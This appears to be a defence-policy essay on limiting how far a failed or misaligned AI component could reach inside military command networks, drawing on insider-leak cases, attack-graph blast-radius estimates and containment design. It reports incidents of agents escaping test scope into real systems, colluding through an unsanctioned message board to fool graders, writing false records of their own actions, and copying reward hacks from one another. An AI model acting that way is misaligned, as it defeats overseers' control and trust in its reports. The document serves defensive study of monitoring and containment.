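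Part of that control is a system of dual command, in which a commander and a political officer share responsibility for a unit. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, says this system gives units a common purpose but weakens unity of command. Jones and colleagues expect it to slow decisions in combat. Dual command might also slow a misaligned AI. If the software required both officers to approve an order, an AI that had taken over the commander's account could not send one alone. But political officers are there mainly to ensure loyalty to the party, and if both officers saw the same false target on the same screen, the second approval would add little protection.

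Xi Jinping's purges have disrupted the top of the command structure. By May 2025, senior leaders in every theater command had lost their posts after investigations. In January 2026 China announced that it was investigating Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who headed its Joint Staff Department. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) expects the purges to hinder the commission and the theater commands in large joint operations but to have little effect on frontline units. New commanders might rely more on software because they have less experience, or avoid it because they don't want to be blamed for its mistakes.

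Corruption could mislead even an AI that works as intended. In March 2024 He Weidong, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, criticized false reports to its leaders. Jones and colleagues give falsified training certificates and invented maintenance records as examples of how corruption could weaken the PLA. If a planning AI in Beijing read such records, it might assign a mission to a brigade whose missiles didn't work. Connecting more databases would help only if some of them contained independent evidence, such as the results of surprise inspections.

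American sources have an interest in the result of this comparison. The Pentagon can cite Chinese strength to justify its budget, and contractors can cite it to sell equipment. The warning in Shephard Media's *China's multi-domain warfare concept could outpace US JADC2, warns ex-general* came from an executive in charge of multi-domain products at a defense company. Accounts of Chinese weakness can have a purpose too. Jones and colleagues wrote partly to balance a literature that dwells on the PLA's strengths, and partly to suggest how the United States could exploit the PLA's flaws.

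Even simple American figures on China's military can be hard to reconcile. The Department of War reports that China had more than 359 intelligence satellites in January 2024 and launched 67 that year. Those figures add up to about 426, but the department gives a total of more than 500, perhaps because the counts use different definitions. If outsiders can't agree on the number of satellites, which they can track from the ground, they are unlikely to know the permissions inside a classified Chinese platform.

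On this evidence, China probably concentrates authority more than the United States does, but nobody has shown that it concentrates network access more. The best-documented example of concentrated access is the American Maven Smart System (MSS). No public source describes a Chinese platform with comparable reach, though one may exist. If the PLA fully connects its theaters, an AI in Beijing could have wide access and direct influence over the few people with authority to act on its reports.

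## What insider leaks show about the reach of one position

Permissions inside American classified networks are mostly secret too, but leaks have exposed some of them. After each major leak, investigators worked out what one employee could open, what the job required and how long the copying went on. These findings describe ordinary accounts on real networks, so they are the closest thing to a public measurement of how much an AI component with such an account might access.

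Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, sent military reports and diplomatic cables to the website WikiLeaks in 2010. Edward Snowden, who worked for contractors at the National Security Agency, gave journalists documents about surveillance in 2013. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified information on the chat platform Discord in 2022 and 2023 and pleaded guilty in 2024.

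| | Manning | Snowden | Teixeira |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Junior intelligence analyst in Iraq | Systems administrator, later analyst, in Hawaii | Apprentice computer technician |
| Networks | SIPRNet (secret), including State Department cables | The NSA's internal network and JWICS (both top secret) | JWICS and other classified systems |
| Duties | Analyzing and mapping threats for a brigade | Maintaining servers and moving files | Maintaining the systems |
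| Amount taken | More than 700,000 documents | About 1.5 million documents, a contested official count | From more than 40 images to about 300, depending on the source, plus retyped passages |
| Time before detection | About 4 months from the first upload | Nearly 11 months from the first mass copying | About 14 months from the first post to his arrest |
| What changed | New programs to detect insider threats | Two-person controls and fewer privileged users, only partly in place by 2016 | Discipline for 15 people; his group lost its mission |

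### What the jobs required

Manning's work included mapping reported attacks. According to the Army appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Manning*, published on FindLaw, her job also let her open reports from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, files on Guantanamo detainees, and State Department cables. An analyst in Iraq needed the Iraq reports, and the Afghan ones might sometimes have helped. It is harder to see why she needed a cable about a dispute between Iceland, Britain and the Netherlands, which was among the first things she leaked.

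At Manning's trial, a prosecutor spoke of "unprecedented access to classified networks", according to O'Brien's (2013) transcript, *US v Pfc. Manning, Military Prosecutors Opening Statement at Trial on Charges*. But the access came with her job, so other analysts in her section presumably had it too.

Snowden's job in Hawaii included moving large numbers of files between servers, which he could do without reading them. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) found that he also searched colleagues' personal drives, which his job did not require. In March 2013 he became an analyst for another contractor and gained access to more documents.

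Teixeira's case shows the widest gap between duties and access. On quiet nights, his crew's main job was to check the ventilation and answer the phones. He needed a JWICS account to maintain the network, and the account also let him read the intelligence there. According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), technicians need access to systems but "do not require access to intelligence content or products" to maintain them. Some of the unit's members believed anyone with the right clearance and an account could read whatever they found.

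Support jobs can therefore carry wider access than command jobs. A brigade commander can order an attack, but most of the reports he needs concern his own area. The technician who keeps the network running may have to work on any server. Unless the right to repair a server is separate from the right to read its files, the technician can open reports from every region. These leaks can't show how common such accounts are, because investigators rarely examine the accounts of people who never leak anything.

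A support account can often change systems as well as read them. In June 2012 Snowden installed a patch to fix a weakness in some classified servers. The servers crashed, and several NSA sites lost access to the network. The House committee treated this as a mistake. A misaligned AI with the same account could crash the servers deliberately, and wait until the middle of an attack to do so.

### How reliable the counts are

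Manning downloaded about 250,000 cables, and WikiLeaks later published about that many. Manning pleaded guilty to sending only "more than seventy-five", a number that reflects the charge rather than how many were leaked. *Manning's conviction, 35-year sentence upheld* (2014), an Associated Press report in MPR News, gives the total as more than 700,000 documents.

The committee's figure of 1.5 million documents for Snowden covers two jobs and includes some he reached with colleagues' credentials, so it overstates what he could open with any one of his accounts. By August 2016, the press had published or mentioned fewer than 1,500 of them, or less than 0.1 percent. Snowden says he has not given anyone the full set.

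The committee did not interview Snowden, and it relied on other officials' summaries of interviews with his colleagues. An article in Common Dreams (2016) called the committee's published summary "aggressively dishonest" and one-sided. That criticism applies more to the committee's portrait of Snowden than to the list of networks he used.

The Washington Times (2023) reported that Teixeira was accused of sharing more than 40 images, but The Washington Post reported in April 2023 that it had reviewed about 300 photos of classified documents from the leak. Neither figure includes the passages he retyped before he began posting photographs. He took far less than Snowden, but both had access to JWICS. The amount a person takes depends partly on what he wants, so the networks an account can access are a better guide to its reach.

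### Warnings and orders

Members of Teixeira's unit caught him seeking out intelligence four times. In the summer of 2022, somebody saw him reading it on top-secret sites. In September a colleague saw him copying something onto a note. His superiors told him to shred the note, but nobody checked that he had. In October he asked suspiciously detailed questions at a briefing, and his superiors ordered him to "cease and desist". In January 2023 a colleague saw him reading intelligence again.

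Those orders barred him from looking at the reports, but his account could still open them. An administrator could have removed that access, but security officials were never told the full story. The inspector general found that three people in his supervisory chain had deliberately held back what they knew. Some members of the unit feared that the officials might "overreact". Proper reporting could have shortened the leak by several months. But the Air Force found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was posting secrets online.

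Manning's appeal involved a similar gap between rules and software. She argued that she had been entitled to open the cables and that only technical controls could limit access. The judges held that written rules could limit it too. Their ruling settled whether she was guilty, but the rules had not stopped her from downloading the cables.

Snowden's heavy use of storage also drew attention in 2012, when another administrator asked about it, but he gave an explanation that fitted his job. His copying set off no alert for unusual traffic because moving large amounts of data was part of his normal work. Nobody reported him to NSA security until June 5, 2013, after he had failed to return from leave. The first article based on his documents appeared the same day. In Manning's case, a hacker she had confided in reported her to the authorities. These official accounts include no case in which monitoring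 software discovered the leak.

### Reforms and the cases of 2025 and 2026

After Manning's leak, the State Department cut the link between its cable database and SIPRNet. In October 2011 President Obama ordered agencies with classified networks to set up programs to detect insider threats. Snowden began copying files in bulk nine months later.

The NSA responded to Snowden's leaks with a plan, "Secure the Net", that required two people to approve certain data transfers and called for fewer users with special privileges. Congress told the agency to apply a two-person rule to its most powerful administrators, and told intelligence agencies to check clearance holders continuously instead of every few years. The House committee thought a few relatively simple changes would have greatly reduced what Snowden took, or stopped him. But in August 2016 four parts of the plan were unfinished, and the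 Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of privileged users.

Nobody monitored what the night shift printed from JWICS at Teixeira's base, and even a complete reform at the NSA would not have put controls on those printers. When many organizations share a network, a leaker needs only one site with weak controls.

The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, after Teixeira's arrest, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). It relieved the wing's commander, and the Air Force gave the intelligence group's mission to other units. Punishment may make supervisors report concerns sooner, but it doesn't limit what anyone's account can access. Zero trust could limit that access if its rules reflected a technician's duties.

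In August 2026 Nathan Laatsch, a Defense Intelligence Agency employee, pleaded guilty to trying to share secrets with a foreign government (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info*). The FBI had set up a dead drop, a hiding place for the handover, to intercept the material. When the Justice Department charged him in 2025, it described him as an information technology specialist who worked with the agency's insider threat division. An office that watches for leaks has to trust its own staff, and an AI that monitored a network would have to be trusted in the same way.

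On October 23, 2026, the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a software developer for a CIA contractor, and accused him of leaking to his girlfriend, who publishes a newsletter. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) quotes an official alleging that he "reached far outside his own duties". Brinksman has not been convicted, and his public defender declined to comment, according to *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend’s Substack* (Trotta, 2026).

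If the FBI's allegation against the contractor is true, a technical account could still open reports its user didn't need 13 years after Snowden's leaks. But the CIA itself referred the case to the FBI, and investigators matched records of the contractor's access to five reports with later posts, according to EconoTimes' *FBI Alleges Contractor Leaked Information Reflected in Five Classified Reports* (2026). Those records apparently helped identify a suspect, though only after publication. Five reports is also far fewer than Snowden's 1.5 million. Tighter controls on bulk copying may partly explain the difference, or the leaker may have wanted only those five.

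### How an AI component differs from an insider

An AI agent with Teixeira's account could open the same reports he could. If it ignored an order to stop reading them, it could continue until an administrator changed its permissions. If its job were to move data between servers, its normal workload could also hide unusual copying, as Snowden's did.

The leakers could read and copy secrets, but nothing in the official accounts suggests they could assign missions to units. Their leaks could have caused a death only if someone else acted on the information, while an AI with permission to assign missions could cause one directly. The difference is smaller for the harm each could do with false information, because soldiers relied on the maps and reports that analysts like Manning produced. She could have misled her brigade by marking a threat in the wrong place on the map, but an AI with permission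 to edit a shared database could mislead many headquarters at once.

An AI's speed also raises the risk, because it could use far more of what it found than a person could. The House committee thought that even Snowden probably didn't know everything in the documents he took. A person who spent one minute on each of 1.5 million documents would need 25,000 hours, or more than 12 working years. An AI that needed one second for each could finish in about 17 days, and 100 copies could finish in just over four hours.

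Using copies of one model to do the work of a whole section creates another problem, because if the model is misaligned, every copy may share its aims and fail to report the others. Most people with clearances never leak, and one person's decision to leak doesn't make their colleagues do the same. Colleagues also noticed Snowden's storage and Teixeira's note. The threat of prison presumably deters some people, but it may not deter an AI.

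Another difference lowers the risk. An AI on a classified network would need a gateway or a human accomplice to get information out, whereas a person can leave the building with a document or remember what it says.

An AI is also easier to watch than an analyst. It receives and sends everything through software, so an administrator can log every document it opens and every action it takes, whereas nobody can log what an analyst says at home. But somebody still has to examine the log. If 200 agents each took 1,000 actions a day, a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each action would need about 556 hours to check one day's work, so software would have to choose which entries people saw. Warnings also have to reach security officials. Teixeira's superiors wrote memos about him, but these did little good because security officials never received them.

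An AI model could also be tested more thoroughly than a person is vetted. When investigators renewed Snowden's clearance in 2011, they used only the two character references he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend. Testers can put the same AI model through thousands of simulated days in a headquarters before giving it an account. Such tests are useful but not conclusive, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

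Removing an AI should be simpler than removing a person. Some supervisors in Teixeira's wing avoided formal discipline because they had to coordinate it with another squadron. An administrator could block an AI's account without ruining anyone's career. But commanders may hesitate to do so if they have no other way to get the AI's work done.

An AI that can only read data might be safer than a person with the same account, because of the logs and the difficulty of getting data out. That advantage shrinks once the AI can edit shared records or assign tasks to units, because it can then do serious harm without taking anything out of the network. The two-person rule that Congress wanted for NSA administrators would suit such an AI, as long as the second approval came from a person, not another copy of the same model.

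## Estimating how far a failed or misaligned AI component could reach

Investigators worked out how much Snowden and Teixeira could open only after the leaks. An administrator can make a similar estimate for an AI component before she gives it an account, by calculating its blast radius. For each system on the network, she multiplies the consequence of the component misusing that system by the probability that the component reaches it before somebody contains it. She then adds up the results:

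*B* = *c*₁*p*₁ + *c*₂*p*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here *c* is the consequence, *p* is the probability and *n* is the number of systems. A system that the component is certain to reach counts in full, and one that it has a 10 percent chance of reaching counts for a tenth. The formula assumes that the component has already gone wrong, so it doesn't include the likelihood of misalignment. But the administrator has to specify the kind of failure, because a misaligned or captured component might look for further access.

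### From permissions to a graph

Suppose a division headquarters wants an AI component to label vehicles in drone video. The administrator first lists every identity the component could use, including its own service account, tokens that officers lend it, and the accounts of helper agents it may start. She then writes down each identity's permissions.

She then draws a graph in which each dot is an account, a database, a program or a machine. An arrow from one dot to another means that whoever controls the first can read, change or direct the second. If the component can edit the vehicle database, an arrow runs from the component to the database. If the artillery staff's planning program takes its targets from that database, another arrow runs from the database to the program.

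Security researchers have used such drawings, called attack graphs, since the 1990s. In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), Cynthia Phillips and Laura Swiler of Sandia National Laboratories used one to find the paths on which an intruder was most likely to succeed. In *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (2002), Oleg Sheyner and colleagues showed how software could draw the graph from a description of the network. In *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric* (2008), Lingyu Wang and colleagues gave each step a probability and combined the probabilities into a score for the whole network.

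Those graphs mostly describe how an intruder could exploit flaws. For an AI component, the administrator also has to include connections that work as intended. Other people and programs may rely on data that the component can edit. Several systems may accept accounts from one identity service, so a component that can alter that service can enter them all. An update pipeline may install the component's code in programs where it has no account. An administrator who left out these indirect routes could easily conclude that a component with one account and limited permissions was harmless.

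Next, the analyst weighs the consequences. Mission-impact analysis starts with the force's mission and works down to the computers it needs. MITRE calls its version Crown Jewels Analysis. If the mission is to defend an air base, the crew needs accurate tracks, the tracks need radar data, and the radars need synchronized clocks, so an obscure time server may be given a high weight. In *CyGraph* (2016), Steven Noel and colleagues at MITRE combined attack paths and mission dependencies in one graph, so an analyst could trace a weakness in one machine to the operation that would suffer.

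The weight also depends on what the component could do to a system. Reading a munitions database might reveal a plan, while changing it could send a brigade into battle without enough shells. The simplest approach is to treat reading, changing and tasking as separate end points, each with its own weight.

The administrator then estimates how long the problem would take to detect, and adds the time people need to decide what to do and cut the component off. She excludes from the sum any system the component would take longer than this total to reach.

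Finally, she tests the result by giving a test agent the component's account on a copy of the network and seeing where it gets, because a network may differ from its diagram. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. A graph based on their instructions would have omitted that connection.

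Showing that an agent is unlikely to get past a gateway takes many tests. If a test agent failed in all 43 attempts, the true chance of passing could still be as high as about 7 percent. The administrator would need about 300 failed attempts in a row to be reasonably confident that the chance was below 1 percent.

### A headquarters with 12 systems

The table applies the formula to an imaginary headquarters with 12 systems of equal consequence, each of which counts as 1.

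| Design | Calculation | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|
| One shared layer, where the component can write to every system | 12 × 1 | 12 |
| Three groups of four, with a gateway from the component's group to each of the others | 4 + 2 × 0.1 × 4 | 4.8 |
| The same three groups, with a common identity service that the component can alter | 12 × 1 | 12 |

In the grouped design, the component can certainly reach the four systems in its own group. It has a 10 percent chance of getting through each gateway to the four systems behind it. Dividing the network reduces the blast radius by 60 percent.

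A component that can alter the identity service would cancel the whole reduction, because it could create an account for itself in every group and the gateways would accept that account as genuine. If the component had a 20 percent chance of altering the service, the blast radius would be 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 4.8 = 6.24. Protecting the identity service would probably reduce the radius more than improving the gateways, because even perfect gateways would leave it at 5.6.

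The blast radius also depends on how quickly staff contain the component. Suppose the 10 percent chance applies to each day, and a component that does not get through a gateway one day can try again the next. If staff contain it after one day, the blast radius is 4.8. After a week it is 8.2, and after 30 days it is 11.7, almost as high as with no gateways. Repeated attempts would not help against a gateway that has no weakness to find. Dividing a network mostly delays the spread, so it helps only if somebody is monitoring the network.

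### What the total hides

A blast radius of 4.8 systems is an average over several possible outcomes. If the two gateways are independent, the component has an 81 percent chance of staying in its own group of four systems, an 18 percent chance of reaching eight and a 1 percent chance of reaching all 12. If both gateways run the same software, a method that gets past one may always get past the other. If so, the component has a 90 percent chance of reaching only four systems and a 10 percent chance of reaching all 12. The average is still 4.8, but the component is ten times as likely to reach all 12 systems.

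If each of the three groups runs an identical copy of a model, a flaw in the model could result in bad labels reaching all 12 systems without anything crossing a gateway. The administrator therefore has to calculate the blast radius for all the copies together, as well as for each one.

Equal weights can also hide how much the most important system matters. Suppose one of the 12 systems can send fire missions and has a weight of 50 instead of 1. If it is in a different group from the component, the blast radius is 4 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 53 = 9.7. If it is in the same group, the blast radius is 53 + 0.8 = 53.8. With equal weights, both arrangements score 4.8, so the scores give no reason to move that system.

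People will disagree about whether a wrongful strike is 50 or 5,000 times as bad as a false entry on a map, but they may not need to settle this. If one design has the lower blast radius with both sets of weights, the headquarters can choose that design. The total is much more useful for comparing designs than for measuring how dangerous any one design is.

### Agents that left their test environments

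The hardest thing to estimate is the probability that an AI agent will access systems it shouldn't. Several incidents in 2026 provided some evidence, although none took place on a command network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations.

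With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 11 to 35 percent. That rate would also be a poor estimate for a component that labels drone video, because breaking into things is part of a hacking challenge. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust an untested estimate close to zero.

The attack on Hugging Face in July was much larger. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking ability, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators, from the AI evaluation group METR and the research group Redwood Research, counted more than 70,000 messages and files sent in five days. The agents were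 mainly trying to learn how to fool the program that graded their tests. Many of the tests had no permitted solution.

The message board ran on an internal software store that all the agents could use. An administrator who had diagrammed each agent as isolated would have estimated that it could reach only one machine, because she saw the store as a source of software and not as a way for agents to communicate.

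About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one research model, so this was also a case of identical copies failing together. Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that at least 96 contained false records of what an agent had done. The false records they found were small trials and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. A log that a component can influence is therefore weak evidence of how far that component reached.

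*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and that staff traced it to agents using a message board to move through the network. They decided the test didn't need to stop. Two weeks later, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, eventually on 41 of them. In the imaginary headquarters, a two-week delay would raise the blast radius from 4.8 to 10.2, even if the first alert had come within minutes.

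Sabin reports that on July 19, agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. In a separate test that day, another model created an administrator credential for itself. This resembles the case of the shared identity service, in which the divisions between systems no longer limit how far a failure can spread.

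OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the controls that prevent, detect and limit an attack must be independent of one another. It had turned off some safeguards for these tests, and it says the guardrails on its public products would have identified the behavior as unsafe. That is a fair reason not to expect the same rate of trouble from an ordinary product, but it is less reassuring for classified networks, where a model's developer may not be able to see what the model does.

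Smaller incidents can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions on data and submitting a form it shouldn't have, among other things. Some cases involved U.S. government websites. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than in its earlier hacking incidents.

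Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The 81-day delay did little harm, but a false target record that stayed in a military database for that long could do a great deal.

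### Bad behavior that spreads between agents

A graph of permissions shows what one agent can reach, but misbehavior can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by breaking the rules. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent of those that had seen the system accept a teammate's cheat.

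Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Cheating spread somewhat further when links were random than when they formed tight clusters. That difference would favor dividing a network into groups, but the experiment was too small to establish it.

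Suppose 20 planning agents at a headquarters read one another's drafts, and one saves time by skipping the check for schools near a target. If the system accepts its plan, the others might skip the check too. Each would use only its own permissions, so the administrator would need to add arrows between agents that read the same shared record.

Catching cheats may not stop other agents from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheats still cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped much more when they came before the system accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82 percent when the cheat was labeled as accepted.

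Restarting the agents might help more. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat went straight on to a new problem, 70 percent of them cheated again. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, 39 percent cheated, not much above the 32 percent among agents that began with an empty record. An administrator who found a bad plan could therefore restart the agent that wrote it and every agent that had read it.

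These results may not carry over to military planning. Every task was a programming problem, most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Results also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is also cautious about the OpenAI agents, because they probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, and so may have needed little persuasion. Vaid's agents had seldom cheated on their own, so the experiments are better evidence that exposure itself can change behavior.

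### One shared layer or several

The example of the imaginary headquarters is a strong argument for dividing networks, but it assumes that staff would contain the component equally fast in every design. With a shared layer, staff can have one log to search and one place to cut off an account. In a divided network, an agent that made one suspicious request in each of three groups might look harmless in each group's log.

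Anthropic's search for past incidents shows the value of keeping records together. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a case from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using simple software to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else as serious. A military with its records on dozens of separate networks would find such a search much harder.

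Whether consolidation reduces the blast radius depends on how fast the component acts compared with how fast its monitors can stop it. If a component altered one system an hour, and staff with a single log stopped it after three hours, it would reach only three of the 12 systems. If staff with three separate logs needed ten hours, it would have time to alter all four systems in its group and try both gateways. In that case, the shared layer would be safer. But a program can alter 12 databases in a few seconds, too fast for a person reading a log to stop it. Unless an automatic monitor can block the harmful change itself, a shared layer with broad write permissions remains the worse choice.

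A headquarters could divide the permission to change data among several groups but still copy all their logs to one place over one-way links. Investigators would get a complete view, and a component that took over the log server would have no route back to the other systems.

A central shut-off switch is harder to make safe because it has to send commands into every group. An intruder who captured it could disable all 12 systems at once, so it belongs on the graph with a high weight. The headquarters could reduce the danger by giving each group a switch for its own components and requiring two people to use the central one.

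### Shutting off a component in wartime

The Army has shown that it can isolate a single application. In 2026, monitoring tools automatically quarantined an NGC2 application, and investigators then looked into whether somebody had compromised it, Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division told Axios. The public account doesn't give the investigators' conclusion, how long the detection took, or how often the tools quarantine a harmless application. The incident is encouraging evidence that automatic containment works, but it doesn't provide a number for the formula.

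AI companies are building similar tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. For any behavior such a tool detects, the time to containment is close to zero.

Automatic shut-off can also disable a component that is working properly, because monitors raise false alarms. Suppose a component misbehaves on one day in 1,000. A monitor catches 90 percent of those days but also raises an alarm on 1 percent of ordinary days. Over 100,000 days, it would raise about 90 real alarms and 999 false ones, so about one alarm in 12 would be real. Shutting the component off after an alarm would make sense only if leaving a bad one running did more than about 11 times as much harm as losing a good one.

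On a quiet night, a headquarters can go without a program that labels drone video for an hour with little harm, so it should shut the program off if it suspects a fault. During a missile attack, losing the software that identifies aircraft could lead to deaths within minutes. But leaving it on could also do much more harm, because a misaligned component in that position could fire on friendly aircraft. The commander needs to weigh these risks before the war, because the crew won't have time during an attack.

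An enemy could also exploit the shut-off. If the enemy knew what kind of message made an application look suspicious, it could send one just before attacking, and the defenders would disable their own software. A rule that shut off every suspicious component would make this easy. If the rule exempted important components, the ones whose failure could reach furthest would keep running even when their monitors flagged them.

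Short of shutting a component off completely, the monitor could take away its permission to task units or change data but let it keep answering questions. It could also require an officer to approve every change for the next hour, or switch the work to another model. These responses require permissions that administrators can adjust separately. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two of its models for all customers after a US order to keep foreign nationals from using them, according to B2B News' *Anthropic suspends AI models after US security warning* (2026). A headquarters that could control an AI only by turning it off for everyone would likewise have to choose, during a battle, between leaving it running and losing it entirely.

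Losing the component does less harm if staff can work without it. A unit that practices with backups, such as the whiteboard maps at Fort Irwin, can risk losing the component by acting on an alarm that may be false. That is probably too risky for a unit that has replaced 2,000 people with 20 people and a program.

Cutting off a component doesn't undo what it has already done. If it changed a school's record to "military facility" before the monitor caught it, other systems may have copied the record, and a planner may have put the building on the next day's target list. The component's errors can keep spreading through the network until someone has traced every change it made and corrected each copy.
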